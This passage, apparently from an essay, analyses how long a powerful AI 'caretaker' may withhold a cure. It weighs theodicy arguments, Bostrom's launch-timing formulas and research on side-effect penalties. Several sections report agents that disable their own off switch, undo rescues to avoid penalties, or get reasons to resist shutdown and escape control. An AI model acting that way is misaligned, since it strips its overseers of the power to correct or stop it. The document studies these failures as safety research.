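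Hardship can also make people braver and kinder. The woman's family may become more compassionate by caring for her, but her own development ends when she dies. Sterba argues that people who gain in this way from a serious wrong would morally prefer that someone had prevented it, and her family would presumably feel the same about her death. A caretaker that relied on this reason would also take sides on the value of suffering, so its policy would lack neutrality of justification.

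Another reason is that people need a regular natural order, because they can plan and learn from mistakes only if actions have predictable results. This is a fair objection to a caretaker that secretly catches every falling child, since parents might stop watching their children. A medicine is different because it works through the laws of nature, and anyone can find out what it does. The need for regularity therefore supports giving help under public rules rather than withholding it.

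In *Could a Good God Permit So Much Suffering?* (Sterba and Swinburne, 2024), Swinburne argues that benefactors such as parents and the state have a right to let people suffer when this is necessary for some good, and that God, as a far greater benefactor, has a far greater right. A caretaker that has already cured diseases and fed people might have some claim to such a right, but one that has done nothing for anyone has none. Swinburne's argument therefore fits first aid better than it fits non-intervention.

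Some believers say that God has reasons for allowing evil that are beyond human understanding. Luis Oliveira (2023), in *God and gratuitous evil*, suggests that theism is in trouble because it is hard to make sense of a perfect God whether or not he has reasons that justify all the evil people see. The appeal to unknown reasons is weaker still for a caretaker. Believers who make it already trust that God is good, but people can't take a machine's goodness for granted, and a badly designed caretaker could give the same excuse. Moreover, the caretaker is waiting because it doesn't yet know what people would want, so the considerations it has missed may favour releasing the cure.

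According to NDPR's *God, Suffering, and the Value of Free Will*, a review of a book by Ekstrom, she accepts Peter van Inwagen's more modest idea that God could permit an evil that serves no purpose itself, because a greater good might require that some evil of that kind occur. A caretaker could defend the length of its wait in the same way. Ending the wait one day earlier might do no damage, but it has to end on some day. This is a reasonable defence of a somewhat arbitrary deadline, but it doesn't explain why people must go without the cure until then.

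### How a caretaker differs from God

A caretaker didn't create the world. This protects it from the charge that it inflicts all the world's suffering by sustaining the world, but it also means the caretaker can't use Mooney's defence of God.

The caretaker isn't omniscient either, so unlike God, it can honestly offer the excuse that it might be wrong about what the cure would do to society. But it knows that the woman will die without treatment, and it is much less sure about the social damage it fears.

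A caretaker can't compensate the dead. Mooney asks anyone who doubts that pressing the creation button is permissible to imagine that every creature in the new universe will later enjoy a heavenly afterlife. *In Answer to the Pauline Principle*, a reply to Sterba, argues that the victims of terrible evils may reasonably consent to their suffering. A caretaker that waits ten years can't ask the dead for their consent either. It could ask the woman on the first day, but it would have to be prepared for her to refuse. If it could rebuild people from records of their brains, her death might be more like a long absence, though many people would doubt that the rebuilt woman was the same person.

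The difference that helps the caretaker most is that it is waiting to learn what is right. God is supposed to know this already, so defenders of God can't give that reason. But a defence like Swinburne's also requires that allowing the suffering be the only possible way to secure the good. The designers of a caretaker should have to meet a similar standard. The extrapolation procedure can study the woman's wishes at least as well if she is healthy, and it can learn nothing new from her once she is dead. Withholding the cure is therefore necessary only if releasing it would distort the verdict more than the deaths would.

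## What a wait costs and how models decide when to end it

A caretaker can weigh the harm of waiting against the risk of a wrong verdict only if it has some measure of both. The harm is easier to measure. Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That comes to about 7,000 an hour, 62 million a year and 620 million over the ten-year wait in the example of the withheld cure. About 28,000 people die if the caretaker spends four hours double-checking its plans.

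A superintelligence could not save everyone, because people would still die in accidents and wars, and treatments take time to make and deliver. But Bostrom notes that most people who die now die of ageing or other medical problems, which a superintelligence should be good at treating. Even if it could prevent only half of all deaths, 310 million people it could have saved would die during a ten-year wait.

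### Who pays for a delay

Nearly five million children under five die each year. Most live in poor countries, and many die of infections or birth complications that doctors already know how to treat. A caretaker could save these children without curing ageing or upsetting anyone's idea of a natural lifespan. The fear of unwelcome social change is therefore a much weaker reason for letting them die than for leaving ageing untreated during the wait.

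Among adults, waiting is worst for the old, the sick and the poor. Bostrom concludes that they should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, because they are less likely to survive a wait and have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. Policymakers who accept prioritarianism, the view that the worst off should get extra weight, therefore have a reason to prefer a shorter wait.

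Some people think the old lose less by dying because they have already had a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would favour much longer delays, but he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it today. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that the woman of 84 would want to reach 85, but weaker evidence of how much she would value several more centuries.

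Delay also harms animals. People slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals for food each year, many after lives spent in crowded sheds. If the caretaker ended farming, most farmed animals would never exist, so the harm from waiting is their suffering rather than their lost years. People disagree enormously about how much that suffering matters. If each animal counted for 1/140 of a human death, including animals would raise the yearly harm from waiting about tenfold.

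The largest calculated loss falls on people who don't exist yet. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay critical of Bostrom's timing paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Bostrom wrote that reducing this risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That reduction is one chance in 100 million, so the claim values the future at 10¹⁶ lives or more.

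Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites, showed that even very long delays can be the best choice for someone who counts future people equally, if the delays lower existential risk. This is because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose each year of delay wastes one billionth of the resources that humanity could ever use. A delay of ten million years would then waste 1% of them, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. Even a long reflection, a proposed era in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible, would waste almost none of these resources, though everyone now alive might die before it ended.

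### Surgery or Russian roulette

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people who are already alive. He compares the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The patient may die on the operating table, but will also die without the operation. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which some opponents of building superintelligence use, because anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. A caretaker has no risk-free option on its first day either, because 170,000 people die every day if things stay as they are.

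Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He also assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Somebody with that death rate for life could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

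(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Bostrom writes in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies in the launch. Under the inequality, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people in exchange for very long lives for the rest. When a forum reader objected that almost everybody would find the second deal horrifying, Bostrom answered that the inequality shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. This second point relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, so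 a caretaker that carried out the deal itself could not rely on it as easily.

### The best time to launch

Safety research can lower the risk while people wait, so the choice is really about timing. Bostrom assumes that the probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). People die at a rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. Someone's expected remaining years of life are then

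E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the years that success would bring. The total is greatest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if this number is negative. Some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are as follows. "Progress of 10% a year" means that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

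| Safety progress | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when progress is fast because the work is soon done. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths, unless the initial risk is very high. Waits are longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

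These figures probably overstate the short-term harm of waiting. Bostrom sets the annual death rate before launch at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. In a population of eight billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so fewer people die in the early years of a wait than he assumes. The best moment to launch depends on the death rate at that moment. If we put the real rate of about 0.8% into his formula, with an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years. Allowing for an aging population would shorten it slightly.

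The formula also gives such different answers for two people who care only about living longer that an average would suit neither. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year and the 84-year-old woman has about a 10% chance of dying each year. An immediate launch is best for her at any risk below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that a successful launch would give her, so she should wait as long as she stays that healthy and the risk keeps falling.

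### Discounting and quality of life

Many economic models discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only about 33 years, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best delay. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best policy in Bostrom's tables changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

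Better lives after the launch shorten the best wait. If each year after it is twice as good as a year now, the best wait at 50% risk and 10% progress falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, with discounting still at 3%. But even if the later years were infinitely good, an immediate launch would be best only at risks below about 34%, because people would have even more reason to make sure they reached those years. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, since an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life.

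Bostrom then accounts for the fact that most people wouldn't bet their remaining years on a coin toss that would either double those years or end their lives at once. Assuming a moderate level of this aversion, which he takes from health economics research, lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Launching then would still carry about a 21% chance of killing everyone. Whether that risk is tolerable is a moral question that choosing a discount rate can't settle.

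### What critics say the calculation leaves out

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper considers only people now alive. He calls this a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom present a case for rushing ahead and then say he was only working out the implications of one perspective. He also complains that the paper measures people's well-being and ignores most of their preferences. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept a 95% risk, or even a 1% risk, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks they would find it absurd to be asked what risk they would accept.

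His strongest objection is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody takes such a gamble, though he accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, which is a serious omission in an argument for launching superintelligence because nobody can opt out of the consequences. The omission matters less for a caretaker's cure, which each patient can accept or refuse.

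Forum readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made related objections. One said that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. The reader thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's own wishes and put a utilitarian planner in charge. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He compared the paper's perspective to one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which different moral theories share power, and did not endorse it as the whole truth.

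Another reader argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. The objection is fair under Bostrom's simplest inequality. A 4% chance of living 1,400 years and a 96% chance of extinction is worth 56 expected years, more than the 40 expected without the gamble. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must care about something besides the remaining years of people now alive.

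There was also disagreement about how much most people care about future generations. One side cited nuclear waste and climate policies that plan decades or centuries ahead, while the other cited falling birth rates and politicians who put current citizens first. Somebody asked whether CEV is a version of the perspective Bostrom adopted, since it would consider future people and animals only through the wishes of living people. If so, a caretaker can't assume that future lives count for a lot or for nothing, because the extrapolation procedure has to determine how much they count.

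### A caretaker is already in power

Bostrom models the decision to launch superintelligence, not the choices of a caretaker that already has power. In his tables, the main danger is that the launch kills everyone. A caretaker has already been running for a while without killing everyone, and the remaining danger is that it will carry out a mistaken verdict. That might also kill everyone, or it might give people a safe and prosperous world that lacks something important.

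In most of Bostrom's models, a launch is also the only way to bring the death rate down, but a caretaker can release a cure and keep the extrapolation procedure running. Bostrom considers a similar possibility, in which medicine sharply reduces deaths before superintelligence is launched. In one scenario in his tables, where the system is ready and has an initial risk of 80%, that reduction lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18. At an initial risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3.

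Saving lives therefore gives the caretaker more time to check its conclusions, because waiting does less harm when fewer people are dying. This is a good reason to prefer first aid to non-intervention, even for someone whose main concern is to get the verdict right.

### A simple stopping rule

A rough rule for the caretaker can follow the same logic. Suppose that D people die in each year of the wait, that V lives are at stake in the verdict, and that p is the probability on the first day that the verdict would be disastrously wrong. Further work reduces this probability at a rate r. If the caretaker waits t years, the expected loss is

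L(t) = Dt + Vpe^(−rt).

The first part grows with every year of waiting, and the second part shrinks. Another year is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected deaths from error than it allows in the meantime. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t = ln(rVp/D)/r,

and if rVp is smaller than D, the caretaker should not wait at all. Courts have a comparable formula for interim orders, which weighs the harm of each possible mistake by its probability.

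Suppose D is 62 million, V is eight billion, p is 10% and r is 0.5. On the first day, work on the verdict reduces the expected loss from error at a rate of 400 million lives a year, far more than the 62 million who die, so the caretaker should wait. The two rates become equal after 3.7 years. By then, about 230 million people have died and the risk of error has fallen to 1.6%, which adds an expected loss of 124 million. The expected loss would be 800 million lives if the caretaker acted on the first day and about 625 million if it waited ten years, as in the main example. The ten-year wait is therefore better than acting at once but much worse than stopping after 3.7 years.

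Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Change to the example | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 years |
| V is 10¹⁵, to include future people | 27 years |
| D is ten times larger, to include animals | None |
| p is 1% | None |
| r is 0.25 | 4.7 years |
| r is 1 | 2.6 years |
| D is 90% smaller, because the caretaker treats people while it works | 8.3 years |

With 10¹⁵ lives at stake, the caretaker should let about 1.7 billion people die to get a better verdict. With farmed animals in the calculation and V still at eight billion, it should act immediately. Both results come from views about whether failing to create a person is a loss like a death and how much a chicken's suffering matters, rather than from better information about medicine or computing. A wait can be justified, but its length depends on contested weights, and how to set them is the kind of question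 the verdict was supposed to settle.

The caretaker could try to avoid the problem by using the weights that most people would give today. People could at least debate those weights publicly. But the holding policy would then depend on current opinion about future people and animals, and Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to improve that opinion. The caretaker could also use a range of weights and do only what is good under nearly all of them, but that would probably limit it to something close to first aid.

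Häggström's reaction to Bostrom's earlier work shows how hard it is to agree on V. He dislikes the 2026 paper for leaving out future people. Yet in a 2016 book he wrote that he felt extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians taking literally Bostrom's claim about tiny reductions in existential risk. Someone can reasonably reject both extremes without knowing which number in between to use.

### How fast the risk falls

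The learning rate r looks more measurable, but nobody has measured it for a caretaker. The closest figures come from models of pauses in AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a judgement that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the whole reduction came from a constant rate of learning, r would be about 0.63, and the wait in the basic example would be 3.3 years. But the 75% comes from a forecasting group and is the upper end of the range used in the model. Changing the judgement about the pause nearly doubles the model's estimate of how productive safety research is, from 0.060 to 0.117 a month.

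The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out when a developer should insert a pause of fixed length. Stronger AI models can make safety research more productive, and later findings have less time to go out of date before development ends. Both effects favour a later pause. A caretaker that becomes more intelligent during the wait might similarly learn faster in the third year than in the first.

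Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself, with its help. Progress slows after they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% for five years, and at 2% after that. The best pauses often end just as progress slows. They last 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or higher.

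Diminishing returns matter most for the longest waits. In the 27-year example, the caretaker keeps waiting until the risk of error is about one in eight million. It is hard to believe any procedure for extrapolating human wishes could become that reliable. If the risk can't fall below 1%, the caretaker reaches that limit after 4.6 years, and waiting longer achieves nothing even with 10¹⁵ lives at stake. So a huge V justifies a very long wait only if the designers also think the caretaker could keep learning for all that time.

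### Separate decisions for the cure and the verdict

The rule above treats the end of the wait as a single event, but the caretaker can release the cure before it carries out the verdict, so the cure needs its own calculation. Suppose the cure would prevent 40 million deaths a year, but releasing it might lead to a disaster that kills all eight billion people. If further study would reduce the chance of disaster at the same rate of 0.5, the caretaker should hold the cure back only when that chance is above 1%.

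The chance that the verdict is wrong may easily be higher than that. But the verdict would reshape the world, whereas the cure in the example is medically safe by assumption. The designers would need a plausible account of how longer lives would lead to everyone's death despite a caretaker with decisive power to prevent it. Dictators who live longer are a real danger, but probably not one this large.

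For someone who counts 10¹⁵ future lives, it could be right to withhold the cure even if releasing it carried a risk of only about one in 12 million. Probably nobody, including a superintelligence, could estimate so small a risk for a change to a whole society. The result would mostly reflect how the estimate was made. Withholding the cure might also carry a risk of the same size. For instance, people who learn that the caretaker let their parents die might try to sabotage it.

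### The value of keeping options open

Another reason to wait doesn't depend on the average risk. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop natural land that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that the chance of learning more gives a planner an extra reason to hold back, even if the planner isn't averse to risk. Economists call this reason *option value*.

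Suppose the verdict would give all future societies a permanent constitution. The constitution has a 60% chance of being good, worth 100, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −100. Adopting it today has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. If the caretaker could find out in a year which it is, it could adopt the constitution only if it was good, for an expected value of 60. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the year's delay loses less than 40 in expected value.

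Bostrom's model of safety tests works in a similar way. The decision-maker starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, ranging from 1% to 99%. A system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing each test, and so on for the other levels. Passing a test at the start would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. A fixed date doesn't allow the launch to depend on test results, so a caretaker's designers should specify what evidence would end the wait as well as how long it may last.

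Option value supports waiting only if there is something to learn, acting would be hard to undo, and waiting keeps the choice open. Delaying a permanent constitution may meet all three conditions. Withholding the cure often fails the third, because nobody can reverse a death. Option value is also a better reason to choose a monthly infusion over a permanent repair than the wish to avoid responsibility for killing. If unexpected side effects appear, patients can stop the infusions but may be unable to reverse the repair.

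There is always something more to learn, so a caretaker could use option value as an excuse to wait forever. Bostrom describes how human decision-makers might also delay endlessly. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own reasons to wait another few decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this in a world with several developers, but he is more worried about a single dominant actor. A caretaker has no competitors by definition, so its designers would have to build in a deadline or give someone else the power to end the wait.

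## Experiments with artificial agents told to leave the world undisturbed

Designers who have decided how long a caretaker should wait must still tell it what to do in the meantime, and "keep things as they are" is too vague for a machine. In the late 2010s, AI researchers worked on a small version of this problem. They wanted to give an agent a task, such as carrying a box across a room, without listing everything it must not break on the way. They told it to leave the rest of the world undisturbed, and found that each way of defining "undisturbed" produced its own odd behaviour.

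These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means that they try actions and come to prefer those that earn a higher numerical reward. The designer subtracts a penalty for disturbance from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the actual world and the baseline).

The number β sets how much disturbance matters compared with the task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain this balance with two examples. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, because the time saved by breaking it is worth less than the penalty. An agent making an omelette should still break eggs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

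### Three baselines

Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, and her colleagues compared three baselines.

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *never-acted baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The *stepwise baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had behaved exactly as it did until a moment ago and then done nothing.

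The tests used small simulated worlds made of squares, in which an agent can move one square at a time or stay put. One world is a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and can do so equally quickly whether or not it touches the dish.

With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt. The sushi was uneaten at the start and eating it can't be undone, so the agent avoided a penalty by keeping the person from eating it. Its performance score was 0 on a scale where 1 is best. Agents with the other two baselines left the dish alone and scored close to 1, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agents had done nothing.

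The result also depends on how the designer measures distance from the baseline. One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back there. An agent with that measure and the starting-state baseline did not touch the sushi, but only because it could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so it received the maximum penalty either way. A caretaker with this measure would be in the same position after the first irreversible death of the waiting period, and the penalty would give it no reason to prevent further deaths, however many there were.

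Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which counts the states of the world that the agent could reach from the baseline but can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly. On this measure, breaking a hundred vases is worse than breaking one. This more sensitive measure led the agent to take the sushi.

In another world, the conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off the belt. With the never-acted baseline and the usual form of relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it counts as a disturbance for as long as it stays intact.

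Suppose the agent is penalized 2 points for each step the vase stays intact. If 15 steps remain, leaving the vase safe scores 50 − 30 = 20, while putting it back so that it breaks after three steps scores 50 − 6 = 44. Researchers call undoing the rescue this way *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, because the agent is penalized only once for the rescue and the intact vase then becomes part of the baseline.

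The sushi and vase problems are physically almost the same: an object travels along a belt, and something irreversible happens to it at the end. The right behaviour is to leave the sushi and save the vase only because the researchers judged that people want to eat sushi and don't want broken vases. In the dispute about the woman of 84, defenders of a natural lifespan think her death is like the sushi reaching its customer, while their critics think it is like the vase falling off the belt.

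### From baselines to holding policies

The baselines roughly match three ways of running a waiting period.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Closest holding policy | The woman of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the customer | Saves it | Freezing, applied to particular people and things | Keeps her alive |
| Never acted | Leaves it | Saves it, then lets it break | Non-intervention since the first day | Lets her die |
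| Stepwise | Leaves it | Saves it | Non-intervention from now on | Lets her die, unless saving her is part of the task |

Only the most intrusive of the three baselines has a penalty that gives the caretaker a reason to cure her. But a caretaker using that baseline would also stop children from growing up, because it would treat every irreversible change since the first day as damage.

Guarding combines the task of preventing catastrophes with a penalty for changing anything else. The never-acted baseline is dangerous here. Suppose the caretaker earns a one-time reward for stopping a virus that would have ended civilisation in year one. In the world where it never acted, everyone is dead, so all the survivors count as a disturbance. The caretaker then has the same incentive to undo its rescue as the agent with the vase had. The stepwise baseline suits guarding better because it includes the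 survivors.

The stepwise baseline also has problems. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it, even though its owner wants it to offset the effect of opening the door.

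One recommendation is to return to the never-acted baseline and avoid the wrong kind of offsetting by rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that this gives the agent a new reason to resist being switched off, because its reward continues only while it is running. A caretaker rewarded for each day of survival under its protection would have a similar reason to prolong the waiting period.

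Doing nothing can also be disastrous when an agent is already in control. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in a car that would have been wrecked anyway. For a caretaker that supplies monthly infusions against ageing, doing nothing means making no more of them. Under the stepwise baseline, the patients' deaths would then count as the undisturbed course of events, and the next batch of medicine would count as a disturbance.

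### Keeping options open

Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open closely resembles the approach Krakovna and colleagues took in their 2020 work. They gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out tasks that somebody might set it later, instead of penalising disturbance directly. An agent that broke a vase would lose some of this reward, because it could no longer put flowers in the vase if asked.

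On its own, this reward made the agent take the sushi in every episode, because an eaten dish can't be used in future tasks. The researchers then added a baseline that filters out any task that would have become impossible anyway, and the agent stopped interfering. In a version that used a neural network to estimate the rewards, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05.

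The researchers wrote that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but the agent doesn't cause them, so with the filter "they don't count as side effects". A caretaker with the filter would disregard every option that the woman loses by dying of old age. Without it, the caretaker would have a reason to save her, but also a reason to stop people from using up options that are theirs to use. A designer who wants a caretaker to "leave options open" therefore has to choose between two policies. In both, the options to be kept open are the agent's, and a world in which a caretaker can do anything might leave people very little to decide.

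The 2020 paper also gives an exact definition of interference. Remove the task reward, so that only the reward for caution remains, and let W(π) be the total that the agent expects from following policy π. The reward for caution creates an incentive to interfere if some policy π has

W(π) > W(baseline policy).

If the baseline policy is to do nothing, an agent without a task should do nothing. The researchers proved that their filtered reward always meets this standard in worlds without chance events. A caretaker whose only task is to run the extrapolation procedure is almost an agent without a task. First aid would then count as interference by definition, so the proof can't be evidence that first aid is a mistake.

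### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed another measure of distance, called *attainable utility preservation*. Their agent has its real task and a set of other goals, which may be random. Before acting, it estimates how well it could achieve each of the other goals after the action, and how well it could achieve them if it did nothing for that step. The penalty is the total difference:

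penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the highest score that the agent could expect on goal i. The idea is that the designers may have specified the task wrongly and want to correct it later. Breaking expensive equipment would make many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one they should have specified. By preserving its ability to achieve many goals, the agent is likely to preserve its ability to achieve the right one, even if nobody knows what it is. This is much the same reason that a caretaker has for caution before the verdict.

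The experiments tested the method in five small worlds. In each, the agent was supposed to avoid one action: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a worker. The full version, with the stepwise baseline and a simulation of later effects, passed all five tests. The agent blocked the pallet and disabled the switch when it used the starting-state baseline, and it put the vase back when it used the never-acted baseline.

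The off switch shows why the simulation matters. Suppose one of the other goals is to stay on, and the agent can disable the switch either now or one step later. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, the difference is only 1, because it assumes it could still disable the switch at the next step. If it compares disabling the switch with continuing to do nothing, the difference is about 250, and it leaves the switch alone.

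The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Seizing decisive power greatly increases what an agent can achieve, so an agent with an effective penalty would probably never become a caretaker. But once a caretaker has power, the stepwise baseline treats that power as normal. Giving it up would then be a large change, which the penalty would discourage. If the power will expire by default, however, the penalty would instead discourage blocking the expiry. Designers using this method should therefore make the waiting period end automatically unless somebody acts to extend it.

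*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. It measured side effects by how far certain green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. On the easiest building task, an agent using the method caused 28% of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63% and earned less reward. On a task of removing red cells, it caused about three quarters. On the hardest task, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% and earned 11% more reward.

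A simpler starting-state penalty limited side effects well in the three tasks where little changed by itself, sometimes better than attainable utility preservation did. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually got no reward. A caretaker's world is much more like the task with new cells, because people are born, move house and change their minds every day.

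### Which changes count as harm

Turner and colleagues observe that the starting-state baseline assumes the initial state is already well arranged for the correct goal, while the never-acted baseline assumes that existing processes will arrange it. The stepwise baseline assumes that these processes, including other people, keep adjusting to what the agent does. These assumptions are sensible for a factory or a kitchen, where people have deliberately put most things in their places, but much less plausible for ageing or famine.

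Lindner and colleagues argue that the measure of distance needs value judgements too. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. Making the penalty stronger doesn't help, because the agent then shuts down the plant and still doesn't learn to prefer oxygen. If the agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage using it.

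Whether the penalty applies to all changes or only to losses matters a great deal for the cure. Suppose a caretaker is penalised only for states that can be reached from the never-acted baseline but cannot be reached at all from the actual state. If the woman receives the cure, the caretaker can reach states in which she is alive and can still reach states in which she has died, so the cure incurs no penalty on her account. In the vase world, an agent with this version of relative reachability did not put the vase back. But the measure would not penalise the caretaker for letting her die either, so it permits the rescue without requiring it.

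A measure that counts all changes penalises the cure. But in the experiments with the never-acted baseline, agents whose penalty counted only losses of reachable states or attainable utility disabled their off switch, because staying on is a gain in ability. Agents whose penalty counted all changes left the switch alone. A loss-only penalty therefore gives a caretaker more freedom both to help people and to escape their control. A designer could try using a loss-only measure for medicine and a stricter one for the caretaker's own power, but that again requires a judgement about which changes are dangerous.

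Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value some possible states of the world far more than others, and suggest learning from human feedback how much weight to give each state. A caretaker would need those weights, like the length of the wait, before the verdict that is supposed to supply them.

Designers must also choose the size of the penalty. The obvious approach is to start with a penalty so large that the agent does nothing, then reduce it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that the safe range could be very narrow. Designers might reduce the penalty a million times with no effect, only for the next reduction to turn an idle agent into a dangerous one. In SafeLife, a somewhat larger penalty made the agent more cautious, and a still larger one made it stop moving.

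### Had the caretaker never acted

The never-acted baseline best fits the claim that non-intervention leaves the world alone. It can mean either that the caretaker exists but stays idle or that nobody ever switched it on.

Lindner and colleagues note that the two versions of the baseline differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. In SafeLife, for example, cells next to the agent neither come to life nor die, so the agent disturbs moving patterns just by approaching them. A caretaker's presence would have far larger effects. If its arrival led people to abandon medical research, the first version of the baseline, which includes the caretaker's presence, would count that loss as part of the undisturbed world.

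Armstrong and Levinstein chose the second version and tried to define it precisely. The signal that turns on the AI passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the likely future if the signal gets through with the likely future if it doesn't. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on. If people know that it is on, the news alone could affect economic policy and the development of other AI systems. In that case, perhaps the AI "must either do nothing, or have a large impact".

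A caretaker with decisive power could hardly remain secret while it stopped viruses and rival machines. It is also unclear what would have happened without it. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal failed, the designers would probably just try again, so the world without the AI might contain the same AI a day later. A rival project might also have succeeded and either released the cure or killed everyone. Depending on which of these outcomes the designers assume, withholding the cure either matches the baseline almost exactly or differs from it enormously.

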